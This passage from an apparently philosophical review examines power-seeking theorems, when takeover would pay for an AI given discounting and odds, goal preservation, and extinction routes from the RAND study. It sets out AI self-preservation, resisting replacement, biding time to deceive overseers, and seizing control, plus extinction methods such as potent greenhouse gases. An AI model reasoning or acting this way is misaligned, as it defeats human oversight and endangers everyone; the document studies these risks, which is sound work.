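The proof applies to more than survival, however, and keeping options open can be harmless or even considerate. The proof also implies that a patient robot will usually not choose to stay forever on one particular spot in the middle of a room. A related result suggests that a robot in a room with a vase will tend not to break it straight away, because breaking it would leave fewer options.

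More power isn't always optimal, either. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment where one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because for the rest the more powerful position is a detour.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves its results only for agents that act optimally in finite environments they can fully observe. It conjectures, but does not prove, that very patient agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. According to the paper, nobody yet understood formally when seeking power would disempower anyone else.

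### A robot with four places to end up

Suppose a robot can either accept shutdown or continue and settle in the kitchen, the hall or the garage. It is patient enough that only its final state matters. If each of these four final states gets a random reward in the same way, each is equally likely to be the best. So continuing is the best choice three times in four.

Relabelling the states gives the same answer. Of the 24 ways to assign four different rewards to four states, shutdown gets the highest reward in six, and continuing is better in the other 18.

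The 75% depends on how many states the modeller draws:

| Final states after continuing | Final states after shutdown | Share of reward assignments that favour continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 999 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 3 | 97 | 3% |

Every row could describe the same robot. A modeller who distinguishes 999 spots on the floor instead of three rooms gets 99.9%. Another who distinguishes many ways of being switched off, such as lying in a cupboard or a scrapyard, can get a figure close to zero. To use any row as a forecast, someone would need a reason to think that the robot distinguishes between those states in its goals and that each state is equally likely to be its favourite.

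The theorem guarantees only that at least as many goals favor continuing as favor stopping, so it doesn't supply such a percentage. Turner and colleagues thought that more complex environments probably create stronger incentives to seek power, but they left the question open.

### Thorstad's three objections

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) lists five challenges to results of this kind. Thorstad's later paper on instrumental convergence concentrates on three.

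One objection is that the theorem concerns shutdown, while the argument for human disempowerment depends on a claim about conquest. An AI might avoid shutdown only to finish a routine task, such as washing dishes. Thorstad thinks that shutdown avoidance belongs later in the argument, where it helps explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the AI would try.

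Getting rid of people can close off an AI's options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with, though it could be argued that the best way to keep options open is to take every available resource and prevent human interference. In this model, a powerful agent is one that is well placed to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit humanity or save the whales. Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't show that an AI would seek conquest, since Turner and colleagues only conjectured that the result extends to accumulating resources. Their model doesn't cover what the AI would lose in a fight with humanity or how likely it would be to win.

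His next objection replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but can never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the same theorem most reward functions make it optimal to go there and stay, as in the bottom row of the table.

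Thorstad argues that either response to this example is awkward for anyone who relies on the theorem. If AI systems would go to Dreamland, developers could easily make them safer by telling them about it. If a sophisticated AI would notice that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them alike, then counting states is a poor guide to what it will do. In that case, we can infer little about whether the AI will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

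The second response is surely right, and a defender can build on it. An AI with goals about the outside world would care little which sheep it was counting, but it might care a great deal whether its factories existed. For such an AI, both shutdown and Dreamland would be bad outcomes. Companies train AI systems to get things done in the world, so it seems reasonable to guess that those systems would have such goals. But the theorem was supposed to work without any guess about what training produces.

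The deepest objection is to the relabelling itself. Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He gives helping her a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. A relabelling swaps these values, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail (−150) and murder (−500) to the list doesn't make him any more dangerous, yet 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values now rank a crime highest. The robot's odds of preferring to stay switched on are also 18 in 24.

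Thorstad is honest because of the process that gave him his values, and the count doesn't account for that process. He expects a superintelligence to have learned enough about morality, even from imperfect training, to prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity. That expectation is more doubtful. MIRI and others who expect catastrophe deny that training reliably gives a system the values its makers intend, and his example can't show that they are wrong. It shows only that the number of bad relabellings isn't enough to establish whether catastrophe is likely.

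### Turner's later work and second thoughts

Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They noted that their "most" counts every relabelling equally, although some may be more likely in practice. They also pointed out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but thought it might be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a sequel published the following year, dealt with a different weakness, the assumption that agents are perfect. Turner and Tadepalli considered a range of ways to make decisions, including some that learn from experience and some that are partly random. They found that the tendency to seek power depends on whether a decision procedure is retargetable, meaning that a change to its reward function or some other setting can point it at different outcomes.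 If many more outcomes require power than don't, most settings will point a retargetable procedure at one that does, even if the agent is far from perfect.

This makes the mathematics relevant to a much wider range of systems, but it still counts settings without measuring how likely developers are to choose them. It also does not show that the goal a system acquires will match the reward that developers use. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the theory to trained systems only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on".

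Turner has since come to see this condition as a serious problem. Reward strengthens some of a system's tendencies during training and weakens others, but the resulting system may not be trying to get reward at all. A child praised for practising the piano may grow up to love music more than praise. Turner now says that his 2021 paper mistakenly treated reward as what a trained agent pursues, and that focusing on optimal policies is a misleading way to think about alignment. He thinks the sequel made the same mistake to a lesser extent, and he still considers it informative about agents that choose by looking at outcomes, such as how many diamonds a plan would produce. By September 2024 he was less pessimistic about the technical side of alignment, and most of the risk he still saw came from people misusing AI.

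### Gallow's random desires

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's desires are random, and asks how such an agent, which he calls Sia, would choose. Each complete way the world could turn out gets a random score for how well it would satisfy Sia. The scores all have the same average, and each is as likely to fall above that average as below it by any given amount. They are also independent, so learning how much Sia likes one world gives no information about how much she likes the others. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected score.

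On these assumptions, for any two acts, Sia is just as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if one is exterminating humanity and the other is gardening. So no single act can have more than a 50% chance of being the best one available, because the best act has to beat every alternative, and any act has only an even chance of beating any one of them.

Gallow nevertheless finds three biases.

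Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. The expected score of an act is an average over the worlds it might lead to, and averages of many random numbers tend to lie near the middle. An act that leads to one world for certain has a more extreme score, either very good or very bad, and so is more often the best of the bunch. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected score of an act has a standard deviation of

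σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the worlds it could bring about. For a certain outcome this is σ, and for an even spread over four worlds it is half that.

The effect is modest. In Gallow's example with three acts, the most predictable act has a 38% chance of being best, and the others have 33% and 29%. He also proves that with n acts, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being best, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

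Sia also leans towards keeping her desires, as Bostrom predicted. Suppose she will end up with prize A or prize B. If she changes her desires, she will certainly choose A, but if she keeps them, she can choose whichever she now prefers. She is therefore comparing one random score with the higher of two others, and Gallow concludes that she is more than 50% likely to keep her desires. If all three scores come from the same distribution, the chance is two in three.

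The remaining bias is towards choices that allow more choices later, and it can be very large. In a game Gallow calls "Take or Wait?", Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With four prizes in all, three of the four plans begin by waiting, so waiting is best three times in four. With a hundred prizes, waiting is best 99 times in a hundred, even though each individual plan is best only one time in a hundred.

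This resembles the result of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow's next example shows that a bias towards having further choices may lead Sia to risk her life rather than make sure she will have those choices. She can take a safe option that keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. More plans start with roulette than with safety, so random desires usually lead her to choose roulette.

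Gallow doubts that any of these biases makes human extinction likely. Killing everyone might leave a lot to chance, since people would fight back in unpredictable ways. A world without people might also leave Sia with fewer decisions to make. And one act can be more likely than another and still be very unlikely. If people pick a number between one and a billion, they choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

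A reader of an early draft objected that the models contain nothing like the acts on Bostrom's list. The reader proposed a simulated world that lasts a million steps, in which an agent can gain resources, technology and intelligence early on and use them to shape the world later. The reader thought most random goals would then be better served by gaining these early. Gallow replied that two of his biases would have opposite effects. One would favour seeking power, because more plans begin that way, and the other would count against it, because those plans also leave more to chance. He had no idea which bias would be stronger.

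Another commenter questioned the assumption that Sia's scores are independent, since worlds that share features ought to get similar scores. This is the Dreamland problem again. If Sia likes paperclips, she will like all the worlds full of paperclips, and resources that help her reach one of them would usually help her reach the others. Assuming independence rules out this pattern, so it may understate how useful resources are. Dropping the assumption could strengthen the case for power-seeking, but it would also mean giving up the idea that we know nothing about what she wants.

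### When more power is better for everyone

Gallow and Thorstad mainly argued that earlier writers had failed to show that power is a convergent goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks the claim that power is a convergent goal has some truth and tries to state it exactly. He uses decision trees, in which a series of choices and chance events leads an agent to a final outcome. From any position in the tree, the agent can bring about certain "lotteries", or sets of probabilities for the possible outcomes. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

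His random agent has some preferences but gives no outcome special treatment in advance. Any way of assigning values to outcomes is as likely as the same values in a different order, and no set of preferences is ruled out. He then proves how such an agent chooses between a position A and a position B, under four definitions of what it means for A to give more power:

| A gives more power than B if... | A random agent is... |
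|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | More likely to choose A |
| B's lotteries all lie strictly inside the range that A offers | Almost certain to choose A |
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too, once we swap the labels on some outcomes | At least as likely to choose A as B |
| B's lotteries all lie strictly inside A's range, once we swap the labels on some outcomes | More likely to choose A |

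The strongest result is in the second row. Suppose there are three outcomes. In position B, the agent can give any one of them a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. In position A, it can give its favourite 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. A is better for the agent whatever it wants, unless it is indifferent between all three outcomes. Extra money or computing power might have this effect if it improved the agent's chances of getting whichever outcome it pursued. Tarsney adds that an agent that isn't indifferent would also accept some risk of a bad outcome to get from B to A, provided the risk was small enough.

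Survival fits the first row, with a little idealization. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything. A surviving agent could get the same result by doing nothing, and it usually has other options too.

Gallow had warned that a claim like this can become trivial, because gaining an ability without giving anything up is never a disadvantage, even if it is only the ability to dance the Macarena. Tarsney accepts that his first two results are mathematically simple, but he thinks they matter because they cover survival, information and resources together, and because they imply that agents would give something up to gain power.

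The two philosophers also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Gallow lets Sia care about how she reaches an outcome, so calculating pi after seizing a power station and calculating pi without seizing it can have unrelated scores. Tarsney's agents care only about the final outcome, and a more powerful position can give them better odds of the same outcomes. Tarsney allows that an AI might dislike seeking power as such. If so, no goal could be absolutely convergent, but he suspects that the weaker results would still hold as long as we know nothing about the agent's preferences, because it would be equally likely to like seeking power.

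The conditions in the table are hard to meet because most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither resulting position contains all the possibilities of the other. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

His proof uses two positions, which can be illustrated with four outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that would be perfectly happy with anything except one disaster prefers the first position, because it can rule the disaster out. In the second, the disaster would still have a 1/6 chance. An agent that cares only about one outcome prefers the second position, because that outcome's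 chance is 1/2 there instead of 1/3. We can't say which position a random agent would choose without knowing how common each type of agent is.

### When near-total control is within reach

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, suits both types of agent because no agent that maximizes expected value can do better. Real systems will never have absolute power, but Tarsney shows that coming close to it is almost as attractive. His results therefore predict more about a superintelligence that has a good chance of controlling everything than about an AI in a world of many competing powers. In such a world, even the strongest people and organizations can't hope for total control, and pursuing it is risky and means giving up other good things.

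This is the best mathematical support for step 3 of the argument for near-certain extinction, but it depends on the capabilities described in steps 1 and 4. It also concerns having power, whereas an AI would have to decide whether to try to get it. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1 and a failed one at 0. If it expects 0.9 from cooperating with people, an attempt makes sense only if the chance of success is above 90%. If it expects only 0.1, the chance need only be above 10%. Tarsney says the most interesting question is how likely an AI would be to seek power when it might well fail and failure would be very bad for it. Calculating that likelihood requires assumptions about the AI's values and situation.

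An agent can also have power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. In his sense, each friend has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. Humanity and a misaligned AI would probably meet both conditions, but that is a further assumption about each of them.

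### From "most goals" to a probability

A claim about most possible goals becomes a forecast only when somebody says how likely training is to produce each of them. The probability that a trained system seeks power is

P(seeks power) = Σ P(training produces g) × P(seeks power | g),

where the sum runs over every possible goal g. The theorems are about the last term. They identify situations in which it is high for a large number of goals, but they leave the other term blank.

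The chance that the robot with four places to end up wants to continue depends on how likely each of the 24 ways of assigning rewards is. If all are equally likely, the chance is 75%. If its makers succeed nine times in ten in giving it one of the six that favour shutdown, the chance is 10%. If they reward it only for finishing jobs, and it learns to want exactly that, the chance could be close to 100%. All three figures are consistent with the theorem, so the mathematics gives no reason to think that the risk is small, either.

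When a process favours some possibilities over others, counting them can give a badly wrong estimate of how likely an outcome is. Of the functions that fit a set of training examples, far more fail on new ones than succeed. If training picked among these functions at random, neural networks would almost always fail on new examples, but they often do well.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticize a related argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its makers' aims while planning to gain power. According to this argument, training is more likely to produce a schemer because a schemer could have a wide variety of goals, while a system that isn't scheming must have benign ones. Turner quotes their work at length in his essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* and agrees that the argument provides roughly no evidence.

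Turner adds that the criticism removes a common argument for expecting scheming but doesn't prove scheming impossible. A reader of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* replied that the people usually associated with counting arguments didn't mean this version, which counts functions. Both points are fair. People who expect scheming can still argue that particular features of training, such as long tasks with ambitious objectives, favour dangerous goals. That argument concerns the missing term in the formula, and researchers can look for evidence about it.

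Results about "most goals" can put the burden of proof on anyone who assumes that a very capable AI will be harmless unless someone gives it a desire for power. Ordinary goals can be enough to make it dangerous, given the right opportunity. The exact figure hardly matters for that purpose, and Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But a forecast of 99% needs evidence that training will almost always produce dangerous goals, and counting possible goals cannot provide that.

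## How far ahead the AI itself looks

The drawbacks of seizing power come before the benefits, so its appeal to an AI depends on how much the AI values future outcomes. Thorstad explains that Turner and colleagues' theorem about keeping options open holds for any discount factor, while their conjecture about accumulating resources covers only factors close to 1, where the AI values later rewards almost as much as immediate ones.

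"Time horizon" has three meanings. It can refer to how far into the future an AI's own goals reach (the agent's horizon) or to the period a prediction covers (the forecast period). AI researchers also use it for the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

The length of the tasks an AI can complete, how far ahead its goals extend, and the period a forecast covers don't determine one another. A model might finish a week's worth of programming in an hour and have no goals beyond that. A forecast for the next 20 years might assume an AI with goals for the next million. A forecast covering centuries might not require any AI that plans beyond the next month, if a long series of short-sighted systems each did some damage. Only how far ahead an AI's goals extend affects whether conquest would serve them.

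### When conquest pays

Suppose an AI gets 1 unit a year of whatever it values for as long as it lives peacefully with people. If it seizes control, it gets nothing for ten years and then 2 units a year forever. With a yearly discount factor of γ, the two plans are worth

Peace: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

Seizure: 2γ¹⁰ + 2γ¹¹ + … = 2γ¹⁰ / (1 − γ)

Seizure is better if 2γ¹⁰ is more than 1, which requires a discount factor γ above about 0.933. At that threshold, an agent values something ten years away half as much as the same thing today.

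So far we have assumed that the attempt is certain to succeed. If it instead succeeds with probability p, and failure leaves the AI with nothing, the condition becomes 2pγ¹⁰ > 1.

| Chance of success | Discount factor needed | Years for a reward to lose half its value at that factor |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.933 | 10 |
| 90% | 0.943 | 12 |
| 75% | 0.960 | 17 |
| 60% | 0.982 | 38 |
| 51% | 0.998 | 350 |
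| 50% or less | No discount factor is high enough | – |

The result in the last row follows from the size of the payoff. At even odds, an attempt to get 2 units a year is worth 1 unit a year on average, which the AI already gets without waiting ten years.

These numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If control were worth 100 units a year instead of 2, a 2% chance of success would be enough for an agent with a discount factor above 0.933. Someone who expects doom can reasonably argue that control would be worth that much, since whoever controls the Earth could also use the resources beyond it. A short horizon also gives much less protection against an AI that can act fast. If the takeover lasted one year instead of ten, the original threshold of 0.933 would fall to 0.5, and the threshold at 60% odds would fall from 0.982 to 0.833.

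### Waiting for better odds

Patience makes conquest more attractive to an AI, but it also makes the AI more willing to delay. For example, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 might have a 60% chance of success now and expect a 95% chance in 20 years, perhaps because people will have handed it more of the economy by then. Permanent peace is worth 100 units to this AI, an immediate attempt is worth about 109, and 20 years of peace followed by an attempt is worth about 159.

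The AI would also wait for much smaller improvements. Delaying the attempt by one year is worthwhile if its chance of success rises from 60% to just 60.05%, because the AI still gets its usual unit during that year and loses little by waiting.

During those 20 years, its behavior would be indistinguishable from that of an AI with a discount factor of 0.9, which would not find conquest worthwhile however likely it was to succeed. Grace gives a similar example in her outline of the argument she criticizes. An AI built only to maximize a company's revenue might serve the company well for some time before it had enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that plainly harm society.

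An early period without AI attacks is therefore weak evidence of later safety. It helps rule out AIs that would have acted on the odds they had, including impatient or reckless ones, but it barely helps rule out an AI that expects its position to improve. Tests in which an AI believes it could already succeed would be more informative, if anyone could make them convincing.

Developers retrain and replace their models, so waiting also carries a risk that these figures leave out. Suppose that, until it makes its attempt, the same AI has a 5% chance each year of being replaced by a system that doesn't share its goals. Permanent peace is then worth only about 17 units to it and the 20-year wait about 62. The immediate attempt is still worth 109, so the AI would act at once. It would do so at any odds above about 34%. Going by the table, it would never act at odds below 50%, but the table is based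 on peace yielding 1 unit a year forever.

Replacing AI systems often therefore makes them less likely to wait a long time, but it can make them more likely to gamble early. That may still be better for humanity, since an attempt with a 34% chance of success would usually fail and alert everyone to the danger. A developer could also reduce the pressure to act early by giving AI systems a more secure future, which is close to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's point about how people treat them.

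### Goals with a deadline or a limit

Grace argues that even a perfect maximizer has reason to transform the world only if it puts enough weight on very distant outcomes. For example, someone who mainly wants to win the timed chess game they are playing shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to invest in better chess-playing.

A deadline works much like a low discount factor. Suppose an AI values every year equally up to some date and cares about nothing after it. With the original payoffs, conquest that is sure to succeed is worthwhile only if the date is more than 20 years away. If conquest has a 60% chance of success, the date must be more than 60 years away.

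Developers might give AI systems long-term goals deliberately, or such goals might arise unintentionally in training. Grace thinks the economic incentive for very long-term goals may be weak, because people often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years. She is unsure whether training on fairly short-term goals would produce agents with very long-term ones.

Her economic argument is better at ruling out goals spanning centuries than goals spanning decades, and in the calculation above decades are enough. Even an AI that worked mainly on short tasks might find conquest worthwhile if it had one goal about the distant future and cared enough about it.

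In a footnote, Grace exempts agents with easily satisfied goals from her claim that maximizers want to control everything. An AI that was fully content with 1 unit a year would gain nothing from the doubled income. But it might still want to make its 1 unit secure. If it faced the 5% yearly risk of replacement, and conquest would end that risk, an attempt would be worthwhile if its chance of success were above about 19%.

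A goal can also be finite, one the agent could in principle complete. Bostrom's machine, whose goal is to make 32 paperclips, would have less reason to keep recounting them if it discounted the future enough, or if it treated the job as done once it was almost certain it had finished. Both depend on what the agent values, and a designer might or might not succeed in producing those values.

### Minsky's machine and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

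The best-known example of a finite goal with terrible consequences is an AI designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Wikipedia's article *Instrumental convergence*, Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, suggested that such an AI might take over all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers. In *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a page on the discussion site LessWrong, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing material and exterminates humanity in the process. That page describes the idea as only "possibly" Minsky's.

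On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The next day, independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

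An AI can be capable enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis without first seizing the world's resources. Alpöge's proof used only part of one company's computing power, though he hasn't disclosed how much of Anthropic's he used (Grey Enlightenment, *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan*, 2026). *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes his timeline of the advances behind the proof, which runs from 6 October to 16 November. If a proof is less than six weeks away, even an AI with no other goal has little reason to spend years on conquest first.

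However, Claude's situation differed from that of Minsky's machine. A mathematician was directing Claude to help with a problem. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, credits "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model, and Alpöge writes that he guided the work to the right setting before Claude left him far behind. There is no sign that the proof was Claude's only final goal, or that Claude ever had a realistic chance to take more computers and turned it down.

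The problem also turned out to be solvable with the resources available. Minsky's machine would have a stronger reason to seek more resources if it couldn't solve its problem with what it had, and a machine told to prove something unprovable would never finish, however modest the task looked. Even success might not stop a machine that cared only about being certain, because several independent checks still leave a very small doubt about the proof.

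People who think about AI risk drew opposite conclusions from the event. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the hypothesis the warning sign people most often named in advance. He expects the methods to work for anything people can definitely test, including how to "make AI better at making AI". Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that very powerful AI may be close but doesn't think the proof should raise anyone's estimate of doom. He thinks it was lucky for safety that AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently across the real world.

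Yudkowsky's point bears on how soon AI could become powerful enough for steps 1 and 4 of the argument for extinction, and Snider's bears on the order in which the dangerous abilities arrive. Neither shows how far into the future Claude's goals reach. A model can solve a problem that mathematicians couldn't solve for over 150 years without caring about the distant future.

### Must an agent keep its goals?

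An AI that waits 20 years for a chance to act on a goal must still have that goal when the chance comes. Omohundro and Bostrom expected advanced agents to protect their own goals from being changed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require agents to do so.

They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence relies only on means-rationality, because its proponents want it to apply to a superintelligence with any ends. The three philosophers say that dropping a goal does not make an agent neglect the means to any goal it has.

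One example, in a critic's slightly simplified version, is Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press it. By the second day she no longer has the goal, and she leaves the wall unfinished. She never fails at a goal she has at the time.

The critic, writing on LessWrong, objects that Marian is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she keeps that goal, yet she gives up a necessary means. Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They agree that it is normally irrational for people to leave themselves without the means they will need later, but make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the failure can come only after the goal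 is gone. The critic answers that not taking the necessary means is irrational whether or not a failure follows.

Philosophers had a similar dispute long before people worried about AI. Someone who intends to pass a test, believes that this requires studying and doesn't intend to study is being inconsistent. On the wide-scope view, they can fix this by intending to study, giving up on the test or ceasing to believe that studying is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* records the objection that these don't seem equally rational. Dropping the belief just to escape the inconsistency looks worse than the other two, and many people would also say that giving up looks worse than studying.

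For predicting an AI, it matters more how the system scores the future than whether we would call it irrational. Another commenter wrote down two possibilities. In the first, the agent chooses whatever maximizes

E[V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …],

where s₁, s₂ and so on are future states of the world and V₀ is the agent's present way of valuing them. This agent will usually resist a change of goal, because it judges the results by the goal it has now. In the second, V₀ gives way to V₁, V₂, V₃ and so on, the values the agent will hold at each time. This agent would like to change its goal at once to something very easy to achieve. Southan replied that the argument assumes neither rule, and that abandoning a goal need not satisfy anything.

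Other readers objected that the argument applies only to extremely short-sighted agents. An agent that looks just two steps ahead can see that changing its goal on the first step may make the second step worse, judged by its current goal. Southan rejected this objection too, because the paper is about what rationality requires and doesn't predict what any agent will do.

That reply defends the argument but also limits its use. Southan accepts that keeping a goal is usually rational and normally makes success more likely, and denies only that dropping it is irrational. An AI built on the first rule would protect its goals whatever philosophers decided about Marian, and Gallow's result that even an agent with random desires is more likely than not to keep them would still hold.

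The commenter with the two formulas thinks developers will probably build AIs of the first kind, because people are roughly like that, current models seem a bit like that, and nobody has a good plan for making very useful systems that aren't. Southan found this plausible and said the paper has a narrow target. But the commenter's argument is about what training is likely to produce, not every possible superintelligence.

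### Plans that last for centuries

Predicting what a particular AI would do over several centuries requires assuming both that it cares about outcomes that far ahead and that its goals won't change in that time. An agent that discounts the future by only 1% a year gives an event 100 years away 37% of its full weight, and an event 300 years away 5%, so it would give up a guaranteed benefit in 300 years for one-twentieth as much today.

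The same arithmetic applies to whether an AI keeps its goals. If it has a 1% chance each year of losing its present goals, whether through retraining, replacement or its own choice, it has a 37% chance of still having them after a century and a 5% chance after three centuries. For it to be 90% likely to keep them for 300 years, its yearly chance of losing them would have to be about 0.035%.

An agent of the first kind would try to make its goals that secure, and a powerful one might succeed. But the argument for a centuries-long plan would need to include the claim that the agent expects to succeed. If it expected to fail, it would have reason to act sooner, like the AI in the earlier example that faced replacement.

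However, changing goals doesn't make an AI safe, because a harmless system could acquire dangerous goals as easily as a dangerous one could lose them. One of Southan's readers pointed to work by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks that treats goal drift as a danger in itself. Over centuries, a great many systems with different goals could exist, and a small risk from each could add up even if none of them planned more than a few years ahead. Forecasting that combined risk would require evidence about how often dangerous systems appear and how often people stop them, and how far ahead any one AI plans would matter much less.

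## From taking power to killing everyone

Suppose a misaligned AI has taken control of the world, so the first four steps of the argument have come true. People are still alive, but they might then die because the AI sees them as a threat, takes the matter and energy they live on, or makes the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of its industry.

Soares covers all three in *But why would the AI kill us?*, which is about what an AI completely indifferent to people would do to them. Living things contain energy, so the AI could burn them as fuel. The Sun has far more energy, but the AI can use both, and it gains from burning the biosphere as long as that yields more energy than it takes to collect. If the AI surrounded the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that catches all the light, Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another, which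 could rival the first. Soares thinks killing people would be easier for the AI than guarding against that forever.

### People as a threat

A weak AI has more reason to fear people than a powerful one does. In a comment on Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano says that a weak AI might carry out threats to make people back down, or might be unable to secure its position while they are alive. He thinks this danger is negligible for a very powerful AI, which could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion using less than a trillionth of its resources. Carl Shulman agrees and adds that several superintelligent guards for every living person would use little energy compared with the people themselves.

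However, a weak AI would also find it hard to kill everyone. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report by the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, examines whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, but not whether it would try. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and looked for counterexamples involving nuclear weapons, disease and the climate.

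"On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the explosions would not reach everyone, because people are too widely scattered, and the fallout would not cover all the farmland. The fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

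In the study, disease came closer to killing everyone. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. To get below 4,000, an AI would have to kill all but one person in two million. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be almost 100% lethal, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team couldn't determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, but didn't rule it out.

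The scenario that worked was heating the planet with industrial gases that warm it much more than carbon dioxide does and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says a few hundred megatons, less than the plastic people make each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat, though its authors were unsure what an AI would contribute to it.

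Vermeer lists four things an AI would need in order to succeed:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to get people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep running without people

The last two would make extinction slow. The AI would have to manufacture the gases unnoticed, or keep hunting survivors after the collapse of society had cut off its own electricity and repairs. It could speed this up by combining methods, for example by firing nuclear weapons at any towns that survived a pandemic. The Sociable also quotes the report's warning that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

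In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million people, roughly 0.01%, and the country surrendered. The Observatory argues that once an AI was in control, it could bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

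This is a good objection to using the RAND study as evidence against step 5. An AI that has already won controls the physical systems and has much less need to hide. It would still have to be able to run without people, and to exterminate them deliberately, it would have to want them dead. The Observatory concedes this second condition when it says that extinction would follow "if desired".

New technology could also make it easier to kill everyone, though better weapons wouldn't give an AI a motive to do so. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that the destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. Another jump like that could make a catastrophic nuclear winter much more likely than it is with today's arsenals.

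### How long an AI would need people

A writer who used to support Google's data-centre hardware argues in *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI* that an AI would keep people alive to keep itself running. Computers break constantly, and the spare parts come from a worldwide supply chain staffed by human workers. An AI that killed those workers would soon fail too. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, records a stronger version of this argument, in which superintelligence arrives before machines that can maintain themselves. If civilization then collapsed, the AI would stop working and some humans would survive.

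Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, said an earlier version of the hardware argument counts against "suddenly killing humans" but not against "gradually automating away all humans". The writer accepts that gradual automation may well happen. He imagines people merging with machines over a hundred years and wouldn't consider that a bad outcome. One commenter thought an AI with enough spare equipment might keep its computers running for a decade without maintenance while it built robots to replace human workers.

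So being useful to an AI probably protects people only until machines can do the mining, manufacturing and repairs, and an AI in control would have strong reason to speed that up. The writer proposes a warning sign that anyone could check: a data centre that can operate without people or a global supply chain.

### A gap in the sphere

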